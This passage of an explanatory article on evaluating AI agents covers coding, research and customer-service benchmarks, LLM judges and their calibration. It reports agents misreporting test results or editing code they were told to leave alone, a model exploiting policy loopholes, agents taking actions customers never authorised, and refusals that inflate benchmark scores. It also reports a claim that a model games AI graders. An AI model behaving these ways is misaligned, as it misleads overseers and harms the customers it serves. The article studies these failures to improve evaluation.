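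Shi and colleagues got 172 valid tasks from 522 candidates. They most often rejected a candidate because its tests didn't fail on the version that supposedly contained the bug (141 cases). They rejected another 64 because the agents preparing the tests had broken the rules, for instance by editing the program itself or misreporting results.

The researchers tried ten models in three agent harnesses on 83 of the tasks. The best combinations repaired 68.7% of the bugs and wrote a valid regression test for 77.1%, but no combination identified exactly the faulty lines in more than 20.5%. Averaged over the three harnesses, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired more bugs than Qwen3.8-27B (65.9% compared with 43.8%) but wrote valid tests for fewer (64.3% compared with 73.1%). A developer who changed models based only on repair scores could therefore make the agent worse at writing tests.

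These tasks still have some of SWE-bench's problems. The repair tests come from the developers' own fixes, so they can be too strict or too weak in the same ways, and they don't measure code quality. Every change the agents reviewed contained a bug, so an agent that reported a bug every time would get full marks for detection. A company adapting the method to its own history should also include harmless changes.

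### Grading quality as well as correctness

Some newer suites try to measure what maintainers look for. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one built by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. Some of their criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet before they would merge it, and the rest earn weighted points for quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero.

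Several of the checks address faults described above. One limits which files and how many lines a patch may change. Another runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail, since a test that passes there doesn't detect the bug. A language model can also adjust the names in a test to match those in the patch, so that the test isn't too strict.

A quality criterion can also be too strict. One task requires all warnings to be printed with a function called "LOG_WARNING". Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output was the same as if every line had gone through the function, but the patch failed a blocking criterion because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. The maintainer's concern is reasonable, though in a real review the agent could probably have fixed the problem after one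 comment.

Raising the standard can change which model looks better. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports results on a new version of the benchmark with larger tasks and more blockers. SWE-2 scored higher than Grok 4.7 on version 1.1 (50.0% vs. 47.6%) but lower on version 2.0 (23.9% vs. 28.6%). Cognition keeps the original tasks private to stop models from learning the answers, which also makes it hard for outsiders to check the criteria.

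*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) adds a safeguard against unreasonable criteria. A language model grades each patch for clarity, design and fit with the project, and the researchers discard a task if its reference patch, which comes from the original commits, fails the same grading. METR's 68% acceptance rate for human patches suggests that such a check is worth having.

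A developer can also compare two versions of an agent by asking maintainers which patches they would merge. The developer could use tasks where both versions pass the tests and hide which version wrote each patch. Allowing one round of revision would make the comparison fairer than METR's, and including some human patches would show how strict the maintainers are.

Maintainers miss faults too, especially ones they can't see by reading the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 agent patches that maintainers had merged to make software faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement, while 9 showed no significant gain or made the software slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the patch also passed on the unfixed code. Slow code can still give the right answer, so a test has to measure running time to show whether such a patch worked.

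Other problems appear only after developers have worked with the code for a while. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) therefore recommends measuring whether agents' code stays secure and maintainable after it is merged. Those measurements come too late to help decide whether to release the version of the agent that wrote the code, but they can show the agent's developer whether the tests and reviews used for earlier releases identified the better version.

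## How can a research agent be judged when no test settles the answer?

A developer can run tests on code, even if the tests have faults. But a research agent, which looks for information and writes up what it finds, often produces a report that no program can check. The agent may have to find a single fact, such as a company's revenue in a particular quarter, or reproduce the results of a published paper. Open-ended reports are the hardest to grade, because experts can disagree about what a good one contains.

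### Questions with one checkable answer

Code can compare an agent's revenue figure with the correct one. If the wording of the answer can vary, an LLM judge can make the comparison instead. In BrowseComp, a public test of web research, the agent may need hundreds of searches to find an obscure fact, but the grader only has to check a short answer.

Even when every grade is right, a new version of an agent can score higher mainly because it searches for longer. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, found that the number of tokens agents used explained 80% of the variation in their performance on BrowseComp. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

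This affects one of Anthropic's own results, from a research system in which a lead agent divides a question among subagents that search in parallel. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal suite. But Anthropic's multi-agent systems typically use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while its single agents use about four times as many. The system therefore probably used many more tokens than the single agent, and the comparison doesn't show how the single agent would have done with the same number. It might not have been able to use the extra tokens, because an agent can consider only a limited amount of text at once, and each subagent has its own limit.

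Correct answers can also go out of date. In one of Anthropic's examples, the task is to list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, and that list changes whenever a director resigns. The developer needs to keep such answers current and run both versions of the agent over the same period.

### Reproducing a published result

CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper in computer science, social science or medicine. The agent has to get the code running and answer questions about the results. Many answers are numbers, and some code produces slightly different numbers each time it runs. The benchmark's designers therefore ran each paper's code three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the result of another run 95% of the time. For three runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the standard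 formula is

m ± 4.97 × s

Runs of 96.0, 96.1 and 96.2 give a range from 95.6 to 96.6. But if all three runs give exactly 96.124991, the standard deviation is zero and the range shrinks to that single number, which is why the grader rejected 96.12.

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) explains how Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%. The benchmark's team first ran the model in their own harness, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic then ran it in Claude Code and also reported faults in the grading, which the team confirmed by hand.

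| Harness | Grading | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | Original | 42% |
| Claude Code | Original | 78% |
| Claude Code | Corrected | 95% |

Moving the model to Claude Code changed the agent, but correcting the grading raised the score from 78% to 95% without making the agent any better. The team accepted eight answers that the grader had rejected and dropped one task because its dataset had disappeared from the web.

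Comparing 42% with 95% therefore mixes scores from two graders. With the original grading, the new harness gained 36 points. With the corrected grading, the gain could be anywhere from about 35 to 53 points, because the faulty grader may also have rejected good answers from the old harness. The scores fit a suite of 45 tasks, of which the model solved 19 in CORE-Agent. If the model had also answered the eight disputed tasks correctly there, its corrected score would be about 60%. To measure the harness's effect, a developer would have to regrade both sets of answers.

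The grading faults were less noticeable when the team built the benchmark, because the best agents then scored only about 20%. Claude Opus 4.5 often solved a task by a correct method that the designers hadn't expected, and the grader rejected the result. This kind of grader lowers a strong agent's score more than a weak one's, so it makes an improvement look smaller than it is.

The team's manual check could only raise the score, because it covered only answers the grader had rejected. Graders can also pass bad answers. Kapoor mentions that τ-bench once counted empty responses as successes. A fairer audit would also sample answers the grader had passed, and would check the traces as well as the numbers, since an agent can copy a result from a file without running the code.

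The harness also affected which model looked best. These are the scores with the original grading:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

A developer who replaced Claude Opus 4.1 with Claude Opus 4.5 would have seen the score fall 9 points in CORE-Agent and rise 36 points in Claude Code. The fall is four tasks and could be chance, but the rise is 16 tasks. Kapoor suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weaker models and hinder stronger ones. The better harness, Claude Code, was also cheaper. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Code* page lists a cost of $87 for Claude Opus 4.5's run, and its *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page lists $169 for the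 run in CORE-Agent.

Real papers are often harder to reproduce than those in CORE-Bench. The benchmark leaves out code that takes more than 45 minutes to run, and its questions cover only some of each paper's results. Its designers also kept a second set of papers private until an agent passed 80% on the first. Testing on the second set can show whether the high score carries over to papers that weren't used to choose the harness or correct the grader.

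### Checking an open-ended report

Suppose a city council asks a research agent whether free bus travel would reduce car traffic. The agent reads about schemes in other cities and writes a five-page report. One sentence states that bus trips in a certain city rose by 40% in the first year, and cites a news article. Anthropic recommends combining three checks for work like this:

- Grounding: do the sources support the claims? The grader opens the news article and finds that trips rose by 14%, so the claim fails.
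- Coverage: does the report include the key facts? Before the test, a transport expert lists what a good answer needs, including the effects on bus trips, car traffic and fare income. The agent's report leaves out car traffic, which is what the council asked about.
- Source quality: are the sources authoritative? The news article summarises an evaluation by the city's transport authority, which the agent could have read and cited directly.

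Each check can miss a fault that another would catch. If the journalist had misread the evaluation and written 40%, the agent's claim would pass the grounding check but still be false. A grader checking source quality would have reason to look at the original evaluation.

A change can also improve coverage while making grounding worse. Suppose the old version's report makes 30 claims, of which the sources support 27 (90%), and includes 6 of the expert's 10 key facts. The new version's report makes 60 claims, of which the sources support 51 (85%), and includes 9 of the key facts. The new report is more complete but has nine unsupported claims instead of three. A developer would reject the new version if they measured only grounding but accept it if they measured only coverage. The council might prefer the longer report if its staff will check the claims, and the shorter one otherwise.

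None of the three checks tests the reasoning. An agent could gather accurate, complete and well-sourced facts and still draw the wrong conclusion, for instance by crediting free fares with a fall in traffic that higher fuel prices caused. Anthropic suggests that an LLM judge can also assess whether the report is coherent as a whole. Judging coherence is harder than checking whether a page contains a number, and experts may disagree about it.

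### Starting with twenty queries

Anthropic's team began testing its research system with about 20 queries that represented real use. As an example of how much an early change can help, the team describes a reworded prompt that raises the success rate from 30% to 80%, or ten more successes on 20 queries. If the new prompt fixes ten queries and breaks none, the exact p-value is 0.002.

The same 20 queries are of little use once the agent is good. A statistically significant improvement still requires at least six changed results, which on 20 queries means a gain of 30 percentage points. An agent that already succeeds 80% of the time can gain at most 20.

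To grade more reports than people could read, the team used an LLM judge with five criteria:

- Factual accuracy: do the claims match the sources?
- Citation accuracy: does each cited source support the claim it is attached to?
- Completeness: does the report cover everything the user asked for?
- Source quality: did the agent prefer primary sources to weaker secondary ones?
- Tool efficiency: did the agent use the right tools a reasonable number of times?

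The team tried several judges, but found that a single model call was the most consistent and agreed best with people. The call returned scores from 0 to 1 and a pass or fail. Anthropic's later guide instead recommends a separate judge for each quality. Neither article gives figures for how closely either approach agrees with people, so a developer should try both on a sample of reports that experts have graded.

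Human testers also found a fault that the automated tests had missed. Early versions of the agent consistently chose content farms, websites that produce pages designed to rank highly in search results, over academic papers and personal blogs with better information. A grounding check would not have caught this fault, because the agent could have reported the contents of a poor page accurately. The team added advice on choosing sources to the prompts, which helped.

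### Rubrics, pairs and reference answers

An LLM judge can grade the bus report in several ways:

| Method | What the judge sees | Question for the judge | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | One report and a list of criteria | Does the report state how car traffic changed? | Vague criteria lead to inconsistent grades |
| Pairwise comparison | Two reports on the same question | Which report would help the council more? | Both reports may be bad |
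| Reference-based grading | One report and an expert's answer | Does the report reach the same findings as the expert? | A good report may differ from the expert's |

Pairwise comparison works well for choosing between two versions of an agent, because the judge doesn't have to decide what separates a score of 0.7 from 0.8. A release gate also needs a rubric or a reference answer, because the better of two reports may still be too poor to send to a customer.

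In a pairwise comparison, the order of the two texts can affect the verdict. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models how likely it was that one research proposal was better than another, and swapping the order of the proposals changed the answers by up to 25 percentage points. If a developer always shows the new version's report first, a judge that favours the first text will make the new version look better than it is. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and average the results. This stops the bias from favouring either version, but doesn't make the judge better at recognising quality. In Baig and colleagues' tests, the models most sensitive to order also tended to be less accurate, even after averaging.

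LLM judges can also reward writing that looks good to a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression rather than a measurement, but the problem would be serious for anyone using an LLM judge to compare an older model with a newer one.

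### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

Calibrating a judge means comparing its grades with those of experts on the same reports. Two numbers summarise the result:

- Sensitivity is the share of acceptable reports that the judge passes.
- Specificity is the share of unacceptable reports that the judge fails.

As with faulty tests of code, the observed pass rate combines correct passes with mistaken ones:

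observed = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. It passes 62% of the old version's reports and 69% of the new version's. The formula gives true rates of 60% and 70%, so the real gain is ten points instead of seven.

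That calculation assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both versions. Suppose the new version's bad reports are more persuasive, with smoother prose and more citations, and the judge's specificity falls to 0.7 for them. The new version's true rate is then

(0.69 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.39 / 0.6 = 65%

| Version | Observed rate | Specificity | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 62% | 0.8 | 60% |
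| New, if the judge is equally accurate | 69% | 0.8 | 70% |
| New, if its bad reports are more persuasive | 69% | 0.7 | 65% |

Half of the ten-point gain is gone. If specificity fell to 0.625, the new version would be no better than the old one. The risk is greater for agents that run experiments and keep whatever scores best, because they may keep reports that the judge scores too highly.

The developer therefore needs experts to grade reports from both versions, because grades for the old version alone can't show whether the judge has become easier to fool. Anthropic says occasional human review is enough once a grading system is robust, but it also recommends frequent calibration for research agents. Switching to a new model is a good time to recalibrate because the reports' style is likely to change.

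Calibration takes many expert grades. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 0.8 to 0.7, the developer needs about 290 unacceptable reports from each version. Since most reports are acceptable, experts would have to read well over a thousand to find that many. Having experts directly compare fewer reports from the two versions, without knowing which version wrote each, may take less expert time.

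The correction also increases chance variation. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the formula divides by 0.7, so a standard error of 2 points in the observed rate becomes 2.9 points in the corrected rate, before allowing for errors in the calibration. If a judge guesses at random, its scores contain no information about the reports. Its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, so the formula divides by zero.

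### When experts disagree

Calibration works only if the experts' grades are a reasonable standard. Baig and colleagues studied the task of choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals, on which experts often disagree. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

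Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. Discussion didn't improve overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. When a researcher was very confident in a judgement, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after, but that rise could be due to chance because each figure comes from fewer than 80 comparisons.

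Recordings of the discussions showed why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which a conversation can easily correct. In 23%, they had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Experts grading the bus report could disagree in the same ways.

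For the final test, called TASTE, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. A more direct method, which uses only researchers who had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 of the pairs. Both figures cover only the clearer cases, and agreement on all the proposals was much lower.

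The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues give a margin of error of about ten points, so this is barely distinguishable from guessing. It was also the highest of 19 models' scores, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the top score would typically be about 60%. Some evidence does suggest real ability, since Claude Fable 5 improved from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest, and improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are strong on general agent tests, scored near chance.

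Models made some errors because they paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they were instructed not to. When two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations were based on this, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, though only 18 pairs shared a question. On the 74 pairs with different questions, Claude Fable 5 was right 69% of the time.

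Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. Models given examples often relied on crude rules, such as favoring techniques a particular researcher liked. A developer who adds expert grades to a judge's prompt should therefore test the judge on other reports to see whether it has learned anything more general.

A commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither the researchers nor Claude Fable 5 a fair chance to judge well. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model used few tokens and couldn't search the web. More time might raise both figures, so they are best read as a comparison of quick judgements.

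A judge as weak as Claude Fable 5 was on TASTE is poorly suited to comparing two versions of an agent. Suppose experts would prefer the new version's report in 60% of pairs, and the judge agrees with them 60% of the time, whichever version's report they prefer. The judge will then prefer the new version in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, of pairs. That is so close to an even split that an 80% chance of detecting the preference requires about 4,900 pairs, compared with about 670 for a judge that agrees with the experts 77% of the time and about 190 for one that always agrees.

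Predicting which proposal will lead to good research is harder than checking whether a page supports a claim, so these figures don't apply to every use of an LLM judge. For the bus report, a developer could use a model to check the citations and the list of key facts, and have transport experts decide which version's conclusions are more useful to the council.

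## Does a customer-service agent that passes simulated conversations serve customers better?

Customer-service agents are easier to grade than research agents because they change records, such as bookings and refunds, that code can check. The difficulty is supplying the customers, since developers can't ask hundreds of people to call about invented problems after every change to a prompt. A language model usually plays the customer instead. The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench, released in 2024 by Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents.

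### A flight change in τ-bench

The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks and a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Suppose that in one task a customer with a basic economy ticket, the cheapest kind, wants to leave a day earlier. Under the rules that Yao and colleagues set out, the test would run like this:

1. The agent receives the airline's written policy and 13 tools. The policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket, but the tool that changes flights doesn't enforce this rule, so the agent has to apply it.
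2. The model playing the customer receives a private instruction. It describes who the customer is, what they want and how they react to a refusal. The agent can't see the instruction, and the customer can't see the agent's tool calls.
3. The two exchange messages. The agent asks for the customer's ID and reservation number, looks up the booking and finds that it is basic economy. The customer bought it three days ago without insurance, so the policy rules out cancelling it too. The agent explains this and declines.
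4. The customer ends the conversation, and code compares the final database with the one the task's author expected. Here the expected database is unchanged. If the ticket had been ordinary economy, it would show the new flight and a payment or refund for the difference in price.

The airline tasks depend heavily on the policy. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate fell from 33% to 11% on the airline tasks, but only from 61% to 57% on the retail tasks, where common sense is usually enough. A developer who wants to know whether a new version follows rules better would learn little from the retail score.

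GPT-4o was also inconsistent. Its chance of succeeding in all eight trials of a retail task (pass^8) was below 25%, so customers with the same problem would have received different answers. Consistency matters especially when the agent should refuse a request, because the customer can call again. If an agent wrongly grants a forbidden request in 10% of conversations, a customer who tries five times has a 41% chance of getting it.

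### Newer versions and current scores

In τ-bench, only the agent can act on the database. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom company whose customers also have tools. A customer whose mobile data isn't working can check the phone's status bar or turn off airplane mode, but the agent has to tell them to. Code then checks whether the simulated phone has a connection. When the agent controlled the phone itself, the success rate rose by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and 25 points for o4-mini, so much of the difficulty lay in guiding the customer.

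Scores on these tests rose quickly. The best of the four models that Barres and colleagues tested in June 2025 solved about half of the telecom tasks. That November, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that the model scored 98.2% on telecom, 88.9% on retail and 70.1% on airline.

Sierra's *τ³-Bench* (2026) added a harder test, in which a bank's agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. GPT-5.2 passed about 25% of the tasks, and only about 40% when given the right documents at the start, so applying the rules was harder than finding them. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* page later reported 37.4% for GPT-5.5, with a pass^4 (success in all four attempts) of 20.6%. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* page ranks Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, closely followed by Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. Artificial Analysis has since replaced the test in its main index, so the newest models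 may not have a *τ³-Banking* score.

Many models failed banking tasks by carrying out the expected actions and then taking others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute for a customer who needed a replacement card.

### Passing by doing nothing

In the flight-change task, the agent passes if the database stays the same, so an agent that never replies would also pass. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for a working agent based on GPT-4o.

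This fault can reverse a comparison between two versions. Suppose the right outcome is an unchanged database in 19 of the 50 tasks, and the new version refuses more requests than the old one:

| | Old version passes | New version passes |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where the agent should refuse (19) | 10 | 17 |
| Tasks where the agent should act (31) | 15 | 11 |
| All tasks (50) | 25 (50%) | 28 (56%) |

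The score rises by six points, but fewer customers get the help they are entitled to. The new version may have learned the policy better, or it may be giving up more often. Reporting the two groups separately shows this loss. The developer can also require the agent to give the correct reason for a refusal, so that an empty reply fails. Running a do-nothing agent on any new suite is an easy way to find out how many tasks it passes.

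### Failing by helping the customer

Claude Opus 4.5 failed some tasks like the flight change for the opposite reason. τ-bench's policy lets any passenger, including those in basic economy, pay to move to a higher cabin, and passengers in the higher cabins may change their flights. Claude Opus 4.5 used both rules to upgrade the customer and then change the flight. The expected answer was a refusal, so the grader marked the result as a failure.

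Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in the blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), calls this solution "insightful (and legitimate)". Anthropic's system card more cautiously describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. It adds that the model appeared to act out of empathy, for instance towards a simulated customer who had to travel after a death in the family.

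The upgrade is better for the customer than a refusal, provided that the agent states the price and the customer agrees to it. Whether it's also better for the airline depends on the purpose of the rule. If basic economy is cheap because the airline wants passengers to pay extra for flexibility, the upgrade brings in that extra payment. But according to the system card, the agent could also move the customer back to basic economy afterwards. The customer would then have changed a ticket that the rule doesn't allow them to change, and recovered the cost of the upgrade. If the agent offered this to everybody, the rule would no longer get passengers to pay extra for flexibility.

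Under the policy as written, a paid upgrade should therefore count as a success if the customer keeps it, but not if the agent later reverses it. The system card lists a second loophole, in which the agent cancels the ticket and books a new one. Yao and colleagues illustrate good service in their paper with an agent that refuses to change a basic economy flight and proposes this same solution. Rebooking this way is legitimate when the policy allows the cancellation, for example within 24 hours of booking.

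The airline has to decide which of these routes it accepts, and the developer can then test whether the agent follows that decision. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes once the policy included a statement that it was intended to prevent changes by any route. A developer could write one version of the task in which the policy leaves the upgrade route open and the grader accepts either a refusal or a paid upgrade. In a second version, the policy would prohibit that route and the grader would accept only a refusal. An agent that passes both versions is reading the policy carefully, while one that upgrades the customer in both is ignoring it.

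### Errors in half of the airline tasks

The loophole is one of many faults in the airline tasks. To find others, Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks with success rates below 5% across 13 agents, and for tasks that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones. Two LLM judges then read the policy, the trace and the expected answer. They flagged a task if the agent had followed the policy and reasonably satisfied the customer, so that the task itself was the best explanation for the failure. After checking by hand, the researchers sorted the 25 faulty tasks into three groups:

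| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The expected answer breaks the policy | 9 | The agent must cancel a basic economy ticket although the customer meets none of the conditions |
| The customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The simulated customer cancels a flight instead of asking for compensation |
| The database or grader is wrong | 8 | The tool for upgrading the cabin changes only the price |

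Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original test understated average pass^5 by nearly 50%, because the average rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when they removed the faulty tasks. The two averages imply that the agents' pass^5 on the faulty tasks was only about 1.6%, so removing that half of the suite was bound to roughly double the score. The conclusion is right only if the agents would do as well on repaired versions of the faulty tasks as they do on the sound ones.

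Anthropic did repair the airline tasks in τ²-bench, including those with loopholes, and ran three of its models on both versions:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |

All three scores rose, which supports the view that the faults had hidden real ability. These are average success rates, so they don't show how much pass^5 would rise. The corrections also change which upgrades look worthwhile. On the original tasks, upgrading from Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 raises the score by seven points, and upgrading again to Claude Opus 4.5 adds nothing. On the corrected tasks, only the second upgrade raises the score, by ten points. That is about five tasks, so part of the gain could be chance. Anthropic had an interest in higher scores, but Sierra has since included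 several of Anthropic's corrections in τ³-bench, along with others from an audit by Amazon.

Careful auditors sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. In an earlier audit of the original airline tasks, researchers at Amazon flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which Kirgis and colleagues also flagged. The two teams disagreed about nine tasks, or 18% of the suite.

Even on the sound tasks, pass^5 did not reveal that GPT-4 Turbo gave in to insistent customers about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. An LLM judge counted a violation only if the policy clearly forbade the request, the customer pushed for it and the agent then granted it. Ordinary mistakes, such as cancelling the wrong booking, didn't count. The comparison covers only 13 tasks, so the ratio is imprecise, but a developer can apply the same rule to any set of traces.

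### How realistic are the simulated customers?

A simulated customer can also make a correct agent fail. Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent, and counted the simulated customer's errors. Critical errors, such as contradicting the customer's own goal, made it impossible for the agent to succeed.

| Part of the test | Conversations with a customer error | Conversations with a critical error |
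|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 16% | 6% |

With this simulated customer, even a perfect agent would succeed in only 87% of airline conversations. If the customer's critical errors occurred at random, the agent's pass^5 would be 0.87^5, or about 50%, and those errors would make the agent look inconsistent. If the errors always occurred in the same tasks, its pass^5 would stay at 87%.

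The simulated telecom customers made fewer errors because their tools restricted them. A model that has to check a simulated phone can't easily invent what the screen shows. Better models and instructions also reduce errors. For its tests of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.1 as the customer and added instructions to stop the telecom customer from ending the conversation incorrectly. Scores from two companies may therefore differ because of the simulated customers as well as the agents, so a developer comparing two versions of an agent should use the same simulated customer for both.

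A simulated customer's mistakes can cause τ-bench to fail an agent that handled the request correctly. If a real customer changes their mind and cancels a flight, an agent that cancels it has done its job, but in τ-bench the same agent fails because the expected database still contains the flight. Yao and colleagues suggest that a simulated customer's mistakes are realistic, since real customers also forget details and misunderstand policies. This is a fair point about the conversation, but it doesn't justify the grading.

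Even a simulated customer that follows its instructions perfectly may not behave like a person. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which tested this using τ-bench, concludes that simulated customers are unreliable stand-ins for human ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a way to measure the difference, in which people and models play the customer in the same 165 τ-bench tasks and then rate the agent in a survey. A developer could do this with a few dozen tasks and two versions of an agent. If people and models prefer different versions, the simulated results are a poor basis for deciding which one to release.

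Scores also depend on the conditions of the conversation. When Sierra tested agents that speak to customers, three companies' systems solved 31% to 51% of tasks with clear audio and no interruptions, but only 26% to 38% with background noise, accents, poor connections and customers who cut in. Often the agent misheard a letter in a name or email address, couldn't confirm who was calling and failed the rest of the task. According to Sierra's *τ-voice* page, the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for text agents.

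### Measuring service to real customers

After a release, the company can measure what happens to customers directly. Each of the usual measures can improve while the service gets worse:

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution rate | Conversations in which the agent solved the problem | Customers who gave up may look as if they got help |
| Escalation rate | Conversations that the agent passed to staff | Some requests should go to staff |
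| Repeat contact | Customers who return with the same problem within, say, a week | Some customers leave instead of calling again |
| Satisfaction | Ratings after the conversation | Many customers don't answer, and an improper refund pleases the person who gets it |
| Wrong refunds | Refunds that the policy didn't allow | Customers rarely report them, so staff have to look for them |

A new version could halve its escalation rate by handling requests that it should pass to a human. τ-bench's policy, for example, requires the agent to transfer a customer who wants to cancel a trip after flying part of it. A developer can check whether the new version correctly handled a sample of the conversations that the old version would have escalated.

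Some measures also take longer than others to show a failure. If an agent tells a customer that a seat is booked when the booking has failed, the conversation looks resolved, staff never see it, and the customer may give it five stars. The failure appears only when the customer calls back, so a company that judges a new version on its first day of ratings would miss it.

The company can attribute a difference in these measures to the new version only if it randomly assigns customers to the old and new versions over the same period. Otherwise, a storm that cancels hundreds of flights could make either version look worse.

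### When more resolved conversations lose money

Suppose an airline runs this comparison and finds that the new version resolves 40 more conversations per 1,000. Each additional resolution saves $5 of staff time. The new version also makes 15 more wrong refunds per 1,000 conversations, which cost $200 each.

| Per 1,000 conversations | Change | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved conversations | +40 | $5 | +$200 |
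| Wrong refunds | +15 | −$200 | −$3,000 |
| Net result | | | −$2,800 |

The resolution rate has risen by four percentage points, and satisfaction may have risen too, but the airline loses $2,800. A wrong refund costs as much as 40 resolved conversations save, so the higher resolution rate covers only one of the 15 wrong refunds. The customers who received those refunds wouldn't consider the new version worse, so their ratings can't settle whether it is. A fuller calculation would also include wrongly refused refunds, which save the airline money at first but may drive customers away.

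The airline probably would not have caught the problem with a small test suite. If wrong refunds rose from 5 to 20 per 1,000 conversations, a single run of the new version on 50 tasks that resemble ordinary conversations would have a 36% chance of producing no wrong refunds. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the airline would need about 860 conversations with each version.

The developer can reduce that number by concentrating on the customers who cause the problem. If all the wrong refunds go to customers who press for money they aren't owed, and these customers make up a tenth of the total, the agent's error rate with them has risen from 5% to 20%. The developer could detect that increase with about 75 simulated conversations of this kind per version. To convert the result into dollars, the developer still needs live conversations to find out how often real customers press for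 such refunds.

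## Why do regressions reach users when every test has passed?

In March and April 2026 Anthropic released three changes that made its coding agent, Claude Code, worse. The company had tested each one beforehand, and its tests couldn't at first reproduce the problems that users reported. None of the faults was in the models themselves. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates:

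| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 | April 10 | No fault found |
| Prompt limiting the length of replies | April 16 | April 20 | No regressions |

### A loss that the tests had shown

Claude Code lets users choose how much the model reasons before it acts. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default to high. The model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium. Its tests had shown that this would make results slightly worse.

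The tests had therefore detected the loss, but they couldn't show whether users would accept it in return for speed. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium, which was poor evidence of what they wanted because people often leave defaults alone. Anthropic restored the higher setting after users said they would rather start with better results and choose lower effort for simple tasks. A small average loss can also be large for developers who use the agent mainly for hard tasks.

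Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had made the change quietly, although a spokesperson said the public list of updates included it. Anthropic also says a message inside the product explained the change. Users who miss such notices can report only that the agent seems worse, which makes the cause harder to find.

### A bug that needed an idle hour

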